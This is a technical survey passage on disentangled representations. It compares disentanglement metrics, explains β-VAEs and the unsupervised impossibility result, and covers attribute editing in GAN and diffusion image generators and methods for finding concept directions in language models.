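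Δ(a, b) = |E[z | do(sᵢ = a)] − E[z | do(sᵢ = a, others = b)]|

IRS = 1 − E_a[max_b Δ(a, b)] / M

The notation "do" means that someone sets the value, rather than selecting examples that already have it. M is the largest distance of z from its overall mean when every factor is free to change. Each variable's final score is the highest it gets for any factor.

For example, suppose size is −1 or 1 equally often, and z equals size, plus 2 in the 1% of images with glare. The correlation between z and size is 0.98. But with size fixed, adding glare moves z 1.98 away from its expected value, and the largest possible deviation M is 2.98, so the IRS is only 1 − 1.98/2.98 = 0.34. Suter and colleagues found a similar variable in an image model trained on simple shapes. It ranked in the top 18% for disentanglement by feature importance and the top 33% by mutual information, but in the bottom 4% for robustness.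 It tracked the shape's scale, but changing the position or orientation could also move it considerably.

A variable can have a high interventional robustness score (IRS) without containing all the information about its factor. For example, if a factor s can be positive or negative, the variable z = s² scores 1 because no other factor affects it, but it doesn't record the sign of s. Researchers can estimate the score from existing labelled data if the factors do not cause one another and the data cover enough combinations of them. In a benchmark that contains every combination exactly once, selecting images with a given object size works as well as setting the size.

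MCC, R², DCI and MIG are correlational, based on which values of the factors and learned variables occur together. The IRS uses interventions, but on the factors that produce the input. None of these scores involves changing a learned variable and observing what the network does next.

In the first section's example, the two readings score perfectly on every measure above if sentiment and formality are independent, yet adding the sentiment reader to the activation still raised formality. Mueller and colleagues also found that high MCC and DCI scores did not predict selective steering.

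### What each score counts as harmless

The next table applies the scores to two independent factors, each spread evenly between −π and π, with unlimited data. R² uses a linear probe, and the DCI scores use a probe flexible enough to recover the factors. The last column represents each factor by two variables, its sine and cosine. The completeness score in that column assumes the probe relies on both equally.

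| Score | Reordered and rescaled | Bent: sᵢ³ | Mixed: s₁ + s₂, s₁ − s₂ | Split: sin sᵢ, cos sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC (Pearson) | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| R² | 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Disentanglement | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Informativeness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MIG | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IRS | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The sine and cosine together determine the angle, and no variable contains information about both factors. The symmetry-based definition in the previous section also uses a point on a circle to represent a position that wraps around. This encoding scores lower on MCC, which allows only one variable per factor, and gets 0 on MIG because the sine and cosine are equally informative about the angle. Neither metric is therefore suitable for someone who accepts that definition of disentanglement.

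### Stress tests

The table assumes independent factors, unlimited data and no missing information. Joshi and colleagues tested what happens when conditions like these fail. They used formulas to compute the variables from the factors, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples, so that they knew the right answer and could rule out bad training as an explanation.

**Correlated factors.** Consider two factors with correlation ρ and the mixture z₁ = s₁ + εs₂, z₂ = εs₁ + s₂, where ε is between 0 and 1. Joshi and colleagues show that each factor's correlation with its matched variable is

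(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

With the mixing fixed at ε = 0.5, this value is 0.89 when the factors are uncorrelated and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. It approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1 and has a minimum of 0.87 at ρ = −0.5. In their simulations, mixed representations reached an MCC of up to 0.97.

If ε = 1, the two variables are identical and contain no information about the difference between the factors. MCC is then √((1 + ρ)/2), or 0.97 at ρ = 0.9. Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it doesn't vary with ρ when the mixture is invertible. Here the mixture is not invertible, and R² is (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.95 at the same ρ. So R² can also be high on correlated data when information has been lost.

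Other scores err in the opposite direction. DCI disentanglement fell close to zero under even moderate mixing, so it could barely distinguish a mixture that keeps all the information from a useless representation. It also dipped for perfectly separate variables when one factor was a function of another, because the probe could use either variable to predict both. MIG, like the definitions that Shu and colleagues criticised, penalises correlation even when nothing is mixed. If two balanced yes-or-no factors agree 90% of the time, the variable for one contains 0.531 bits about the other, so a perfect representation has an MIG of only 0.469. In the simulations, the MIG of separate variables fell from about 0.8 to about 0.2 as the correlation rose from 0 to 0.99.

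With enough variables and few samples, some variables will match a factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues generated random variables unrelated to the factors. These scored 0.83 on MCC when the number of variables equalled the number of factors and was half the number of samples. R² stayed near 0 throughout, and DCI disentanglement rose moderately in the smaller samples. They conclude that MCC is unreliable when the number of variables exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples.

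The one-tenth rule needs some care because the chance level of MCC depends on more than the ratio of L to n. Joshi and colleagues' formula for it is approximately √(2 log L / n). When L is half of n, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 variables and 20 samples, 0.21 for 100 and 200, and 0.05 for 4,096 and 8,192. The measured 0.83 is far above the formula's 0.48, which they attribute to the approximation being poor for few variables and small samples. The 0.83 is best read as a warning about very small samples. With 4,096 variables and 400 samples, the ratio is about a hundred times the rule's limit, but the formula gives a chance level of only about 0.2. An MCC of 0.3 would still be unimpressive against that level.

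Most representations of interest have far more variables than known factors. When Joshi and colleagues increased the number of variables in a linear mixture from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80, although every variable was still a mixture. This is probably because, among many random mixtures, a few happen to consist mostly of one factor. The probe relies on those, and the weights ρᵢ give the rest almost no influence on the score. The high score for raw pixels may have a similar cause.

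MCC fell instead when each factor had its own group of variables. It was about 0.85 for the sine and cosine code, and about 0.65 for a code with ten variables per factor, each active over one interval of the factor's range. Both codes allow full recovery of the factors, and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. R² fell sharply for another code, which combined bent copies of the factors with nonlinear mixtures. All the main scores remained stable only when the added variables were rescaled copies of the factors.

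**Missing factors.** If a representation copies some of a set of independent factors perfectly and omits the rest, R² falls in proportion to the number omitted. Joshi and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about the other scores. The caption of its opening figure says that DCI disentanglement stays perfect when nine of ten factors are lost, and a proof in the appendix supports this. The main text instead says that MCC stays at 1, and the measured curves show disentanglement declining steadily.

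The difference seems to come from how the importances are scaled. The proof assumes that a missing factor has no importance for any variable and so drops out of the average. But in Eastwood and colleagues' definition, the importances for each factor add up to 1, even when the probe's predictions are worthless. With three factors and two variables that copy the first two, an even split of the third factor's importance leaves each variable with 2/3 of its total importance on the factor it copies and 1/3 on the missing one. Disentanglement is then 0.42 instead of 1. With only one variable left, it is 0. The measured curves fit this definition.

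MCC stays at 1 because the calculation averages only over matched pairs. Dividing by the total number of factors would make it fall in proportion, as R² does. The effect of a missing factor on both MCC and disentanglement therefore depends on how the software calculates them. For this reason, a paper should report how well each factor was recovered, along with the average.

An omitted factor may also be redundant. When it was the cube of another factor, R² and disentanglement correctly stayed near 1, but when it depended on two others, as voltage depends on current and resistance, none of the scores reflected that no information was lost.

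### Choosing a score

The right score depends on the claim:

| Claim | Score | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can read the factors | R² on held-out data | Says nothing about separation |
| Each variable is a rescaled factor | MCC | Correlated factors, small samples, extra variables |
| Each variable is an invertible function of one factor | D, C and I together | Depends on the probe and the importance measure |
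| Each variable concerns one factor, which may be split | D and I | Inflated when there are many mixed variables |
| Each factor is in one variable | C or MIG | That variable may contain other factors too |
| Other factors never move the variable much | IRS | Needs data with rare combinations |

When factors are correlated, replacing MCC with R² avoids one error, but R² doesn't measure whether the representation separates the factors. If possible, it is better to score the representation on test data in which the factors vary independently. Such data are easy to generate with graphics programs and sentence templates, even when the training data were correlated.

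In Joshi and colleagues' tests with five factors, MCC usually stabilized by 100 samples, while the disentanglement score needed about 500, as did R² for nonlinearly distorted variables. A stable score can still be wrong, as MCC is when factors are correlated. Locatello and colleagues found that rankings of image models were fairly stable across repeated runs with 10,000 samples, but much less so with 100. Several hundred samples seem a reasonable minimum for a handful of variables, and thousands are safer for comparing models.

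Every score also needs a random baseline with the same numbers of variables, factors and samples. Scoring pure noise shows what chance alone produces. An untrained network is a stricter baseline because its variables still contain information about the input. Mueller and colleagues included a randomly initialised SAE for this purpose. A third baseline, for claims about separation, mixes the learned variables with a random rotation and scores them again. If MCC falls only from 0.85 to 0.80, most of the original score did not depend on the factors being separate.

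## Separate factors in image models

Most early attempts to give each factor its own variable used image models. Researchers first tried to train models to separate the factors. Later, many of them searched trained image generators for directions that already changed one attribute at a time.

### Training for separation

The usual starting point was the *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which consists of two networks. An encoder turns an image x into a mean μᵢ and a spread σᵢ for each of a few variables, and draws each zᵢ from the normal distribution with that mean and spread. A decoder then tries to redraw the image from z. In 2017 a team at DeepMind led by Irina Higgins introduced the β-VAE, which maximises

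E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z|x) is from a fixed *prior* p(z), whose variables are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Setting β to 1 gives an ordinary VAE, and most β-VAEs use a larger value.

For one variable, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A variable that doesn't depend on the image has μ = 0 and σ = 1, so its penalty is zero. A variable that encodes a factor with a spread of 0.1 has an average penalty of about 2.3, if its values match the prior overall. With β = 4, the weighted penalty is about 9.2, so using the variable improves the objective only if it raises the log-likelihood of the images by more than that. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026),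 a recent successor to the β-VAE, counts a variable as informative only if its average penalty exceeds a threshold.

Averaged over all images, the penalty splits into two parts, as Locatello and colleagues explain:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

The first part of the β-VAE penalty is the information that the variables carry about the image. The second is the distance between the prior and the distribution of z over the whole data set, and penalising it pushes the variables towards independence. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) notes that values of β high enough to encourage separation often make the reconstructed images less faithful, because less information gets through. It proposes starting with a very low limit on this information and raising it gradually, so that the network can learn one factor at a time, beginning with the one that most reduces the reconstruction error. Two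 other variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, penalise only the dependence between variables.

Papers typically demonstrated the result with a *latent traversal*. The researcher encodes an image, moves one variable from about −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and shows the decoded images in a row. If the object grows and nothing else seems to change, the researcher names the variable "size". The method needs no labeled data, so it works on photographs whose true factors are unknown, and readers can judge the result at a glance.

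A traversal lets a viewer check restrictiveness by eye, for one starting image at a time. The viewer can miss small changes and can't tell from the traversal whether some other variable also changes the size. A good row of pictures also doesn't show that the training method reliably produces such variables.

### Two generators, one set of images

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that unlabelled images alone cannot determine the factors. The idea needs only two of them. Let s₁ be an object's size and s₂ its brightness, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let both be independent and normally distributed. Now rotate them by 45 degrees:

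u₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,  u₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

The density of the original pair is

p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

The joint density of s₁ and s₂ depends only on s₁² + s₂², which equals u₁² + u₂². A rotation also preserves area, so u₁ and u₂ have the same joint density and are therefore independent standard normal variables too.

If a generator g draws images from size and brightness, a second generator can take u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and pass the result to g:

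g̃(u₁, u₂) = g((u₁ − u₂)/√2, (u₁ + u₂)/√2)

Each image is equally likely under both generators, so no one can tell from the images alone, however many there are, which generator made them. In the second generator, raising u₁ by 1 makes the object larger and brighter by 0.71 standard deviations each, and raising u₂ makes it smaller and brighter. A representation that stores size and brightness separately is therefore disentangled with respect to the first generator but mixed with respect to the second.

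The argument also holds for independent factors that aren't normally distributed. One can convert each value to its percentile and then to the corresponding normal value, rotate, and convert back. An object at the 84th percentile for both size and brightness then lands at about the 92nd percentile of one new variable and the 50th of the other. The theorem states that any set of two or more independent factors with a density has infinitely many such one-to-one transformations, in which every new variable depends on every old one almost everywhere and the overall distribution stays the same. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

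The theorem is about arbitrary generators, and a training method may still favor the true factors for the images that people care about. The β-VAE has a bias of this kind. Suppose a unit of size changes the pixels by 3 and a unit of brightness changes them by 1, in perpendicular directions of pixel space. When the spreads σ₁ and σ₂ are small, the information penalty depends only on their product, so we can fix that product at 0.01. If the variables match the factors, the expected squared pixel error is 9σ₁² + σ₂², which has a minimum of 0.06. If they are the rotated pair, the noise in each variable affects both factors equally, and the error is 5(σ₁² + σ₂²), which has a minimum of 0.10. The true factors allow a lower error for the same information penalty because the model can store size, the more visible factor, more precisely.

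If both factors had the same effect on the pixels, the two codes would score equally, so the preference for one code depends on the data as well as the method. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences *inductive biases*, and their theorem implies that some are needed in both the method and the data.

### Choosing among 12,000 models

The same 2019 paper tested whether the biases of existing methods were good enough in practice. It compared six methods, including the β-VAE, at six penalty strengths on seven data sets with known factors. Training each combination with 50 random seeds, which set the starting weights and other random choices, produced 12,600 models. All had the same architecture with ten variables, and the paper scored each model with six measures, including DCI disentanglement and MIG.

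On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the rest to the random seed. A run with a poor setting but a good seed often beat one with a good setting but a bad seed. No method was consistently best, and no rule for setting the penalty worked across data sets.

This variation matters because good runs are hard to recognise without labels. The reconstruction error, the KL penalty, the overall training objective and an estimate of the dependence between the variables can all be computed without labels, but none had a clear relationship with the disentanglement scores. The researchers also tried choosing settings on a labelled data set and reusing them on other data sets. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the chosen settings, with a new seed each time,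 did at least as well as a randomly selected model.

| | Same data set | Different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

One random selection would do at least as well as another in slightly over half of the trials, because of ties. Transferring settings to a new data set therefore helped only a little, and it still could not identify which random seeds would do well there.

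As the penalties grew stronger, the sampled values of z generally became less dependent on one another, as intended. But researchers usually use the encoder's means μ as the representation, and these generally became more dependent, except with a method that directly penalises correlation between the means.

These results are strong evidence against choosing a model by its training loss or judging a method by one attractive traversal. They don't show that all methods are equally good, because the researchers fixed the range of penalties in advance, and some methods might have done better with other values or another architecture. The researchers also found no reliable sign that higher disentanglement let a classifier learn from fewer examples, but they warn that this could change for models that separate the factors more dependably.

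### Information that breaks the tie

Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labeling 0.01 to 0.5% of the images, even imprecisely, was enough to train and identify disentangled models on seven data sets. For half a million images, that is between 50 and 2,500 labels. Scoring the finished models against these labels also solves the problem of choosing among them.

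**Pairs of images.** A model can also learn separate factors from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, such as two frames of a video, without labels for which factors changed. If only the size differs, by Δ, the original variables change by (Δ, 0), while the rotated ones change by (Δ/√2, −Δ/√2). A model that must explain the pair by changing one variable and keeping the other can therefore use size and brightness, but not the rotated variables. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) proves that, under some further assumptions, a model that fits such pairs recovers every factor, though possibly in a different order and with each one separately rescaled or bent. The pairs must vary enough, because if size and brightness always changed together, the rotated variables would fit just as well.

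Shu and colleagues analysed three other kinds of supervision that need little labelling: labels for some of the factors, pairs known to share a factor's value, and pairs ranked by a factor. Each can guarantee less than it seems to. Pairs that share a size, for example, guarantee only consistency, so the size variable may still affect brightness.

**Interventions.** An experimenter can change one factor's distribution and compare the images before and after. Suppose a photographer varies the lighting more, raising the variance of brightness from 1 to 4 without affecting size. Brightness and size stay uncorrelated, but the rotated variables both rise to a variance of 2.5 and acquire a correlation of 0.6, so one change to the lighting would look like a coordinated change in two variables and their relationship. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026), a paper on causal representation learning,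 cites several theorems about learning from interventions, including some for cases where it is unknown which variables were changed.

**Assumptions about the generator.** The third option is to assume more about how factors affect an image. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, require small changes in different factors to move the pixels in perpendicular directions:

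(∂f/∂zᵢ)·(∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for all i ≠ j

Here f is the function that turns factors into images. They also assume that no effects appear only when several factors change together. Under these conditions, they prove that unlabelled images determine independent factors if at most one factor is normally distributed. A second result allows the factors to depend on each other, as long as every combination of their values is possible. They see this as an answer to the impossibility theorem. In their experiments, models trained to satisfy the condition recovered the true factors.

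The size and brightness example shows where the limit on normal factors comes from. If the two factors change the pixels by a₁ and a₂ in perpendicular directions, the dot product between the effects of u₁ and u₂ is (a₂² − a₁²)/2. The condition excludes the rotated pair unless a₁ and a₂ are equal, which is also when the β-VAE scores the two pairs equally.

Familiar concepts may not satisfy the condition. Take a disc of radius r and brightness b on a black background. Making it brighter changes all its pixels, and making it larger changes the pixels at its edge. Because both changes affect the edge, their dot product is πrb, which is never zero. Size and brightness would therefore not count as separate concepts for this disc. Simon and colleagues could accept this conclusion, since they treat perpendicular effects as part of what a concept is, but a user who wants a size slider might not accept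 it.

In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties of a representation. It is *statistically* identifiable if retraining the model gives the same representation, up to a simple transformation, and *structurally* identifiable if it matches the factors that generated the data. They prove that retraining a model from a broad class gives nearly the same internal representation, up to a rotation, reflection or shift, provided the later layers do not distort distances much. *Independent component analysis* (ICA), which searches for the most independent coordinates, can then remove most of the remaining ambiguity.

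If two independent factors are spread evenly over a square, a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. The coordinates are then no longer independent, because when one is extreme, the other must be near the middle of its range. ICA can detect this dependence and rotate the diamond back. The impossibility theorem also covers evenly spread factors, but its transformations have to bend the square, and the limit on distorting distances restricts bending. Two normal factors form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so ICA can't help there.

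Matching the true factors requires a similar assumption about how the world produces the data. Given that assumption, Nelson and colleagues train an ordinary autoencoder and then apply ICA to its variables. On several synthetic benchmarks, this method was competitive with some of the best specialised models. It also separated biological variation from technical differences between batches in a large model of cell microscopy images, which improved predictions on new data. So the extra pressure of a β-VAE isn't essential. On real images, however, nobody can check the assumption directly, and a representation could be wrong even if every training run produces it.

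Noise in an image can also depend on the hidden factors. In a chest X-ray, for example, how deeply a patient breathes in affects the image and may depend on the disease. Li and colleagues prove that the hidden factors can still be recovered as a group if this dependence disturbs the data only slightly, and they bound the error when the disturbance is larger. Recovering the factors one by one requires them to be independent and to have sparse effects.

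### Attribute directions in face generators

While this theory developed, image generators improved until their pictures of faces looked like photographs. Many were *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), in which a generator learns to turn random vectors into images that a second network, trained to detect fakes, classifies as real. These generators were not trained to separate factors, so researchers looked for useful directions in the finished models, using classifiers to label the images.

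In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generated 500,000 faces from each generator and used a classifier to score pose, smile, age, gender and glasses. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and found the plane that best separated the two groups of input vectors. The unit vector n perpendicular to this plane is the attribute's direction, and adding a multiple of it, αn, to an input vector edits the face.

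The edits worked, but they also changed other attributes. The researchers measured these changes by running the classifier again on 2,000 edited faces. The table gives the average change in each score for two directions in PGGAN, an early generator of high-resolution faces. A positive change in the gender score means the face looks more male.

| Direction | Pose | Smile | Age | Gender | Glasses |
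|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.03 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Glasses | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The direction for glasses changed the gender score more than the glasses score. Age, gender and glasses were also strongly correlated in the training photographs, where older men were more likely to wear glasses. If a generator's inputs are normally distributed and its attribute scores depend linearly on them, the overlap n₁·n₂ between two directions equals the correlation between their scores. A correlation in the data can therefore become a side effect.

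The age edit moved the glasses score by 0.08, while the glasses edit moved the age score by 0.19. This difference is consistent with the linear picture, because the classifier's age score responds more strongly to its own direction (0.50) than its glasses score does (0.24). If the steps were equally long, each side effect should equal the overlap between the two directions times the affected score's response to its own direction. The two cases then imply similar overlaps, 0.08/0.24 = 0.33 and 0.19/0.50 = 0.38.

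To reduce such effects, Shen and colleagues use *conditional manipulation*, which subtracts the overlap between directions, as in the first section. For example, they remove the gender component from the age direction. In their examples, faces that had looked more male when aged now kept their apparent gender, and glasses could be added without changing age and gender. In one face with both corrections, the hair blended into the background, a change that neither correction guarded against. The evidence is mainly example faces, so it is hard to say how much of the side effect remained on average.

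StyleGAN, a newer generator, transforms its random vector into a second one, w, before generating the face. The attribute directions for w were almost perpendicular, so there was little overlap to subtract. Edits to w also disturbed other attributes less than edits to the original vector, especially when the edits were large. But making a face older could still add glasses. Nearly perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee that an edit will change only one attribute, perhaps because the generator isn't linear or because the classifiers didn't find exactly the right directions.

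Shen and colleagues also used a face-recognition model to measure how much each edit changed the person's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. The age edit scored 0.53 in PGGAN and 0.28 when applied to StyleGAN's w. The gender edit scored 0.61 and 0.40. When only the third and fourth of StyleGAN's 18 layers received the edited vector, the gender score changed by 0.44, nearly as much as the 0.45 for all layers, but identity still changed by 0.37. A face-recognition model may reasonably classify a man and a woman as different people, so it is debatable how much of this change is a side effect. That depends on whether the specification says to keep identity fixed.

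### Single channels and attribute dependency

In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) studied the step after w in StyleGAN2, the next version of the generator. Each layer converts w into *style parameters*, one for each channel. A channel is one of the many maps that a layer computes across the image. The 9,088 style parameters together form StyleSpace.

Using classifiers for 31 facial attributes, they compared StyleSpace with w on the DCI scores. StyleSpace scored 0.75 for disentanglement, against 0.54 for w, and 0.87 for completeness, against 0.57. As the previous section explained, both scores can rise simply because there are more variables, and StyleSpace has 9,088 while w has 512. The completeness scores can be roughly corrected for this. If each attribute were spread evenly over k variables, w's score would correspond to a k of about 15 and StyleSpace's to about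 three. A second comparison is fairer because it gives every layer its own copy of w, making 9,216 variables in total. StyleSpace still scored higher, with 0.63 against 0.54 for disentanglement and 0.81 against 0.64 for completeness.

To find the channel for an attribute, Wu and colleagues averaged the style parameters of faces with that attribute and ranked the channels by how consistently they deviated from the average over all faces. They then inspected the top 30 candidates by eye. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that they judged to give disentangled control on its own, although they note that the earrings channel was entangled with gender. The top-ranked candidate worked for 14 of the 16. Often 10 to 30 example faces were enough, compared with the 20,000 that InterFaceGAN uses for each direction.

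They found no such channel for the other ten attributes, which included "young", "big lips" and "high cheekbones". A word like "young" covers several visible changes, and the model had separate channels for wrinkles, grey hair and glasses. High cheekbones go with smiling. Some of these failures may therefore be due more to the labels than to the generator.

Looking at faces cannot settle how much else an edit changes, so Wu and colleagues proposed a measure called *attribute dependency*. It compares the classifiers' outputs before and after the edit, using their raw scores, or *logits*, before conversion into probabilities. Let Δlᵢ be the change for attribute i, σᵢ its standard deviation over many generated images, and k the number of attributes other than the target. Then

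mean-AD = E[(1/k) Σᵢ |Δlᵢ|/σᵢ],  max-AD = E[maxᵢ |Δlᵢ|/σᵢ]

The formulas printed in the paper omit the absolute value signs, without which increases and decreases would cancel out.

Every method has to change the target by the same amount, because otherwise a method could score well by barely editing the image. For each face, the researchers search for the edit strength that moves the target's logit by a chosen number of standard deviations. They also include a control that changes only the generator's random noise, which leaves the face essentially the same, to measure how much the classifiers' outputs vary without a deliberate edit.

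On gender, grey hair and lipstick, the single channels had a lower mean-AD than the InterFaceGAN directions at every strength tested. They also had a lower mean-AD than GANSpace, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the generator and leaves people to work out what each one does. The single channels had the lowest max-AD too, which matters because an average can hide one large side effect. If one of 30 other attributes changes by 1.5 standard deviations and the rest stay the same, the mean-AD is only 0.05, but the max-AD is 1.5.

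Attribute dependency is measured with classifiers, so their errors affect it. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier could miss strong lipstick on a man, because lipstick and gender were correlated in its training photographs. Partly for this reason, they use changes in the classifier's logits, which tracked the visible attribute better than its final classifications did. Even so, an edit that only made a face more feminine might count as adding lipstick. The measure also misses changes to anything without a classifier, such as the background.

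### Sliders for diffusion models

Diffusion models, which largely replaced GANs for generating images from text, start with random noise and remove a little at each step. To do this, a network guided by a prompt estimates the noise ε in the current image x. Rewriting the prompt is a poor way to change one attribute, because adding "old" to "picture of a person" can change the whole composition.

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, change the network's weights instead. Each slider is a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small correction to a weight matrix W₀ built from two thin matrices B and A:

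W = W₀ + αBA

The number α is the slider's position. To train an age slider, one could compare the model's noise estimates for "old person" and "young person" and teach the adapter to reproduce the difference. But the model may associate old age with a particular race or gender, and the difference would then include that association. The method therefore lets the user list concepts p to preserve, such as the names of races, and puts each of them into both prompts:

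ε\*(x, c) = ε(x, c) + η Σₚ [ε(x, (c₊, p)) − ε(x, (c₋, p))]

Here c is the prompt to be edited ("person"), c₊ and c₋ describe the two ends of the slider, and η sets the strength of the training target. Because c₊ and c₋ name the same race, the part of the estimate due to race should largely cancel.

The researchers tested the age slider on 2,500 images. To measure the target change, they used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how much better each image matched a description of the edit. They used LPIPS to measure the perceptual distance between the whole edited image and the original. The last column is the share of images in which the person's race or gender changed.

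| Version of the slider | Rise in CLIP score | LPIPS | Race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without preserved concepts | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The list of preserved concepts cut the side effect by more than two thirds without shrinking the target effect. Restricting the adapter to a low rank also helped. But race or gender still changed in a tenth of the images. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge these remaining side effects and call for a better, preferably automatic, way to choose which concepts to preserve.

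A slider for rust shows the clearest advantage over Prompt-to-Prompt, an editing method that manipulates how the model attends to words. Both methods raised the CLIP score by about the same amount (7.60 for the slider and 7.67 for Prompt-to-Prompt), but the slider changed the image much less, with an LPIPS of 0.09 against 0.25. Sliders preserve the image partly because they switch on only after the original model has performed the first denoising steps, which fix the layout. Switching them on later preserves more of the image but weakens the edit.

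Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures, for attributes that are hard to put into words. The researchers tested this with eye size, using another model to outline the eyes so they could measure their area. The slider increased the average eye area to 2.75 times the original, a relative change of 1.75, close to the 1.84 in the training pairs. The LPIPS distance from the original images was 0.06. Custom Diffusion and Textual Inversion, two methods that teach a model new concepts from example images, changed eye size only about half as much (0.97 and 0.81), and their LPIPS distances were more than three times as large.

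The later *FreeSliders* (2025) requires no training and extends sliders to audio and video. *CASL* (2026) searches for sparse features inside diffusion models that align with chosen concepts, and uses Concept Sliders as a baseline. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) trains a small adapter on very few examples to turn the lights in a scene on or off, with positive and negative weights giving opposite states.

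LPIPS can penalize a correct lighting edit. Turning off a lamp should also remove its reflections and darken the walls, but all of these changes would increase the LPIPS distance from the original. An edit that dimmed only the bulb would score better and look wrong. Attribute classifiers partly avoid this problem because researchers can use them to check that the furniture is still the same, but someone has to decide in advance which attributes to check.

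## Finding a direction for a concept in a language model

Researchers usually look for a concept's direction in a language model by comparing the model's activations on texts that do and don't express the concept. The methods differ in the data they need and in whether they find a vector used to detect the concept in the activations or one used to make the model express it.

### Averages and probes

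The simplest method is the *difference of means*. The researcher runs the model on two sets of texts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean(h | concept present) − mean(h | concept absent)

This takes no training, and about a hundred labelled texts can be enough. But v contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, whether or not it relates to the concept.

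Suppose a positive review adds the vector a₁ to the activation and a formal one adds a₂. If 80% of the positive examples are formal and 20% of the negative ones, then

v = (a₁ + 0.8a₂) − 0.2a₂ = a₁ + 0.6a₂

With the first section's values, a₁ = (1, −0.75) and a₂ = (0, 1.25), this equals (1, 0), the same vector that raised formality by 0.6 there. Using pairs of reviews that differ only in sentiment removes the second term. Equal shares of formal texts in the two sets also remove it, if the vectors add. Random sampling balances the shares only roughly. With 50 texts in each set and a 50% chance that each text is formal, the shares typically differ by about 0.1, which leaves about a tenth of the formality vector in v.

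Imbalances between the positive and negative examples can be easy to miss. In *AxBench*, a benchmark of steering methods (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, with instructions to work the concept in. The negative examples were normal answers from the model to be steered. The two sets therefore also differ in which model wrote them, and a difference of means would include that difference in full.

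The weights of a linear probe trained on the same texts can also serve as the direction. The probe is trained only to classify correctly, so it learns to ignore coordinates that vary for other reasons. With balanced data in the example above, the difference of means is (1, −0.75), the right vector for writing sentiment. A probe trained on the same data gives (1, 0), the reading vector, because the second coordinate also varies with formality.

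A probe can also rely on correlated concepts. For example, if the French texts used to train a probe for French are disproportionately about men, the probe could partly learn to detect men (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*).

### Features and swaps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so researchers have to work out which feature represents the concept. One way is to run labelled texts through the SAE and pick the feature whose activity best separates them. The feature's encoder vector can then be used to detect the concept in the model's activations, and its decoder vector to add the concept to them. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats the decoder vector as the representation of the feature, on the grounds that an encoder vector, like a probe, may reflect more than the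 signal of interest.

SAEs can also filter a difference of means. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep only the features whose average activity differs most between the positive and negative texts, and compute the direction from those. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting raised the success rate from 38% to 46% for a concept they call AI coordination and from 16% to 26% for sycophancy, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. Each test had only 50 prompts, so a difference of two percentage points is one prompt, and picking the best of four settings favours the filtered version. The filter also can't remove the contamination described above, because it would keep a formality feature that is active in 80% of one set and 20% of the other.

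*Distributed alignment search*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns from interchange interventions. It needs pairs of inputs and the answer that the model should give after a swap. For instance, the model should call a positive review negative once it has received the sentiment of a negative one. Let U be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1. The swap is

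h′ = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The method replaces the part of the activation that lies in the subspace spanned by the columns of U and keeps the rest. Training freezes the model's weights and adjusts U to make the desired answers as likely as possible. When U has only one column (k = 1), the result is a single direction.

This method chooses directions by their effect on the model's answers, not by correlation, and it can handle concepts that take up several dimensions. But if every training example tests the target concept, training doesn't penalize side effects. A multi-task version adds examples where the swap should leave answers about other concepts unchanged.

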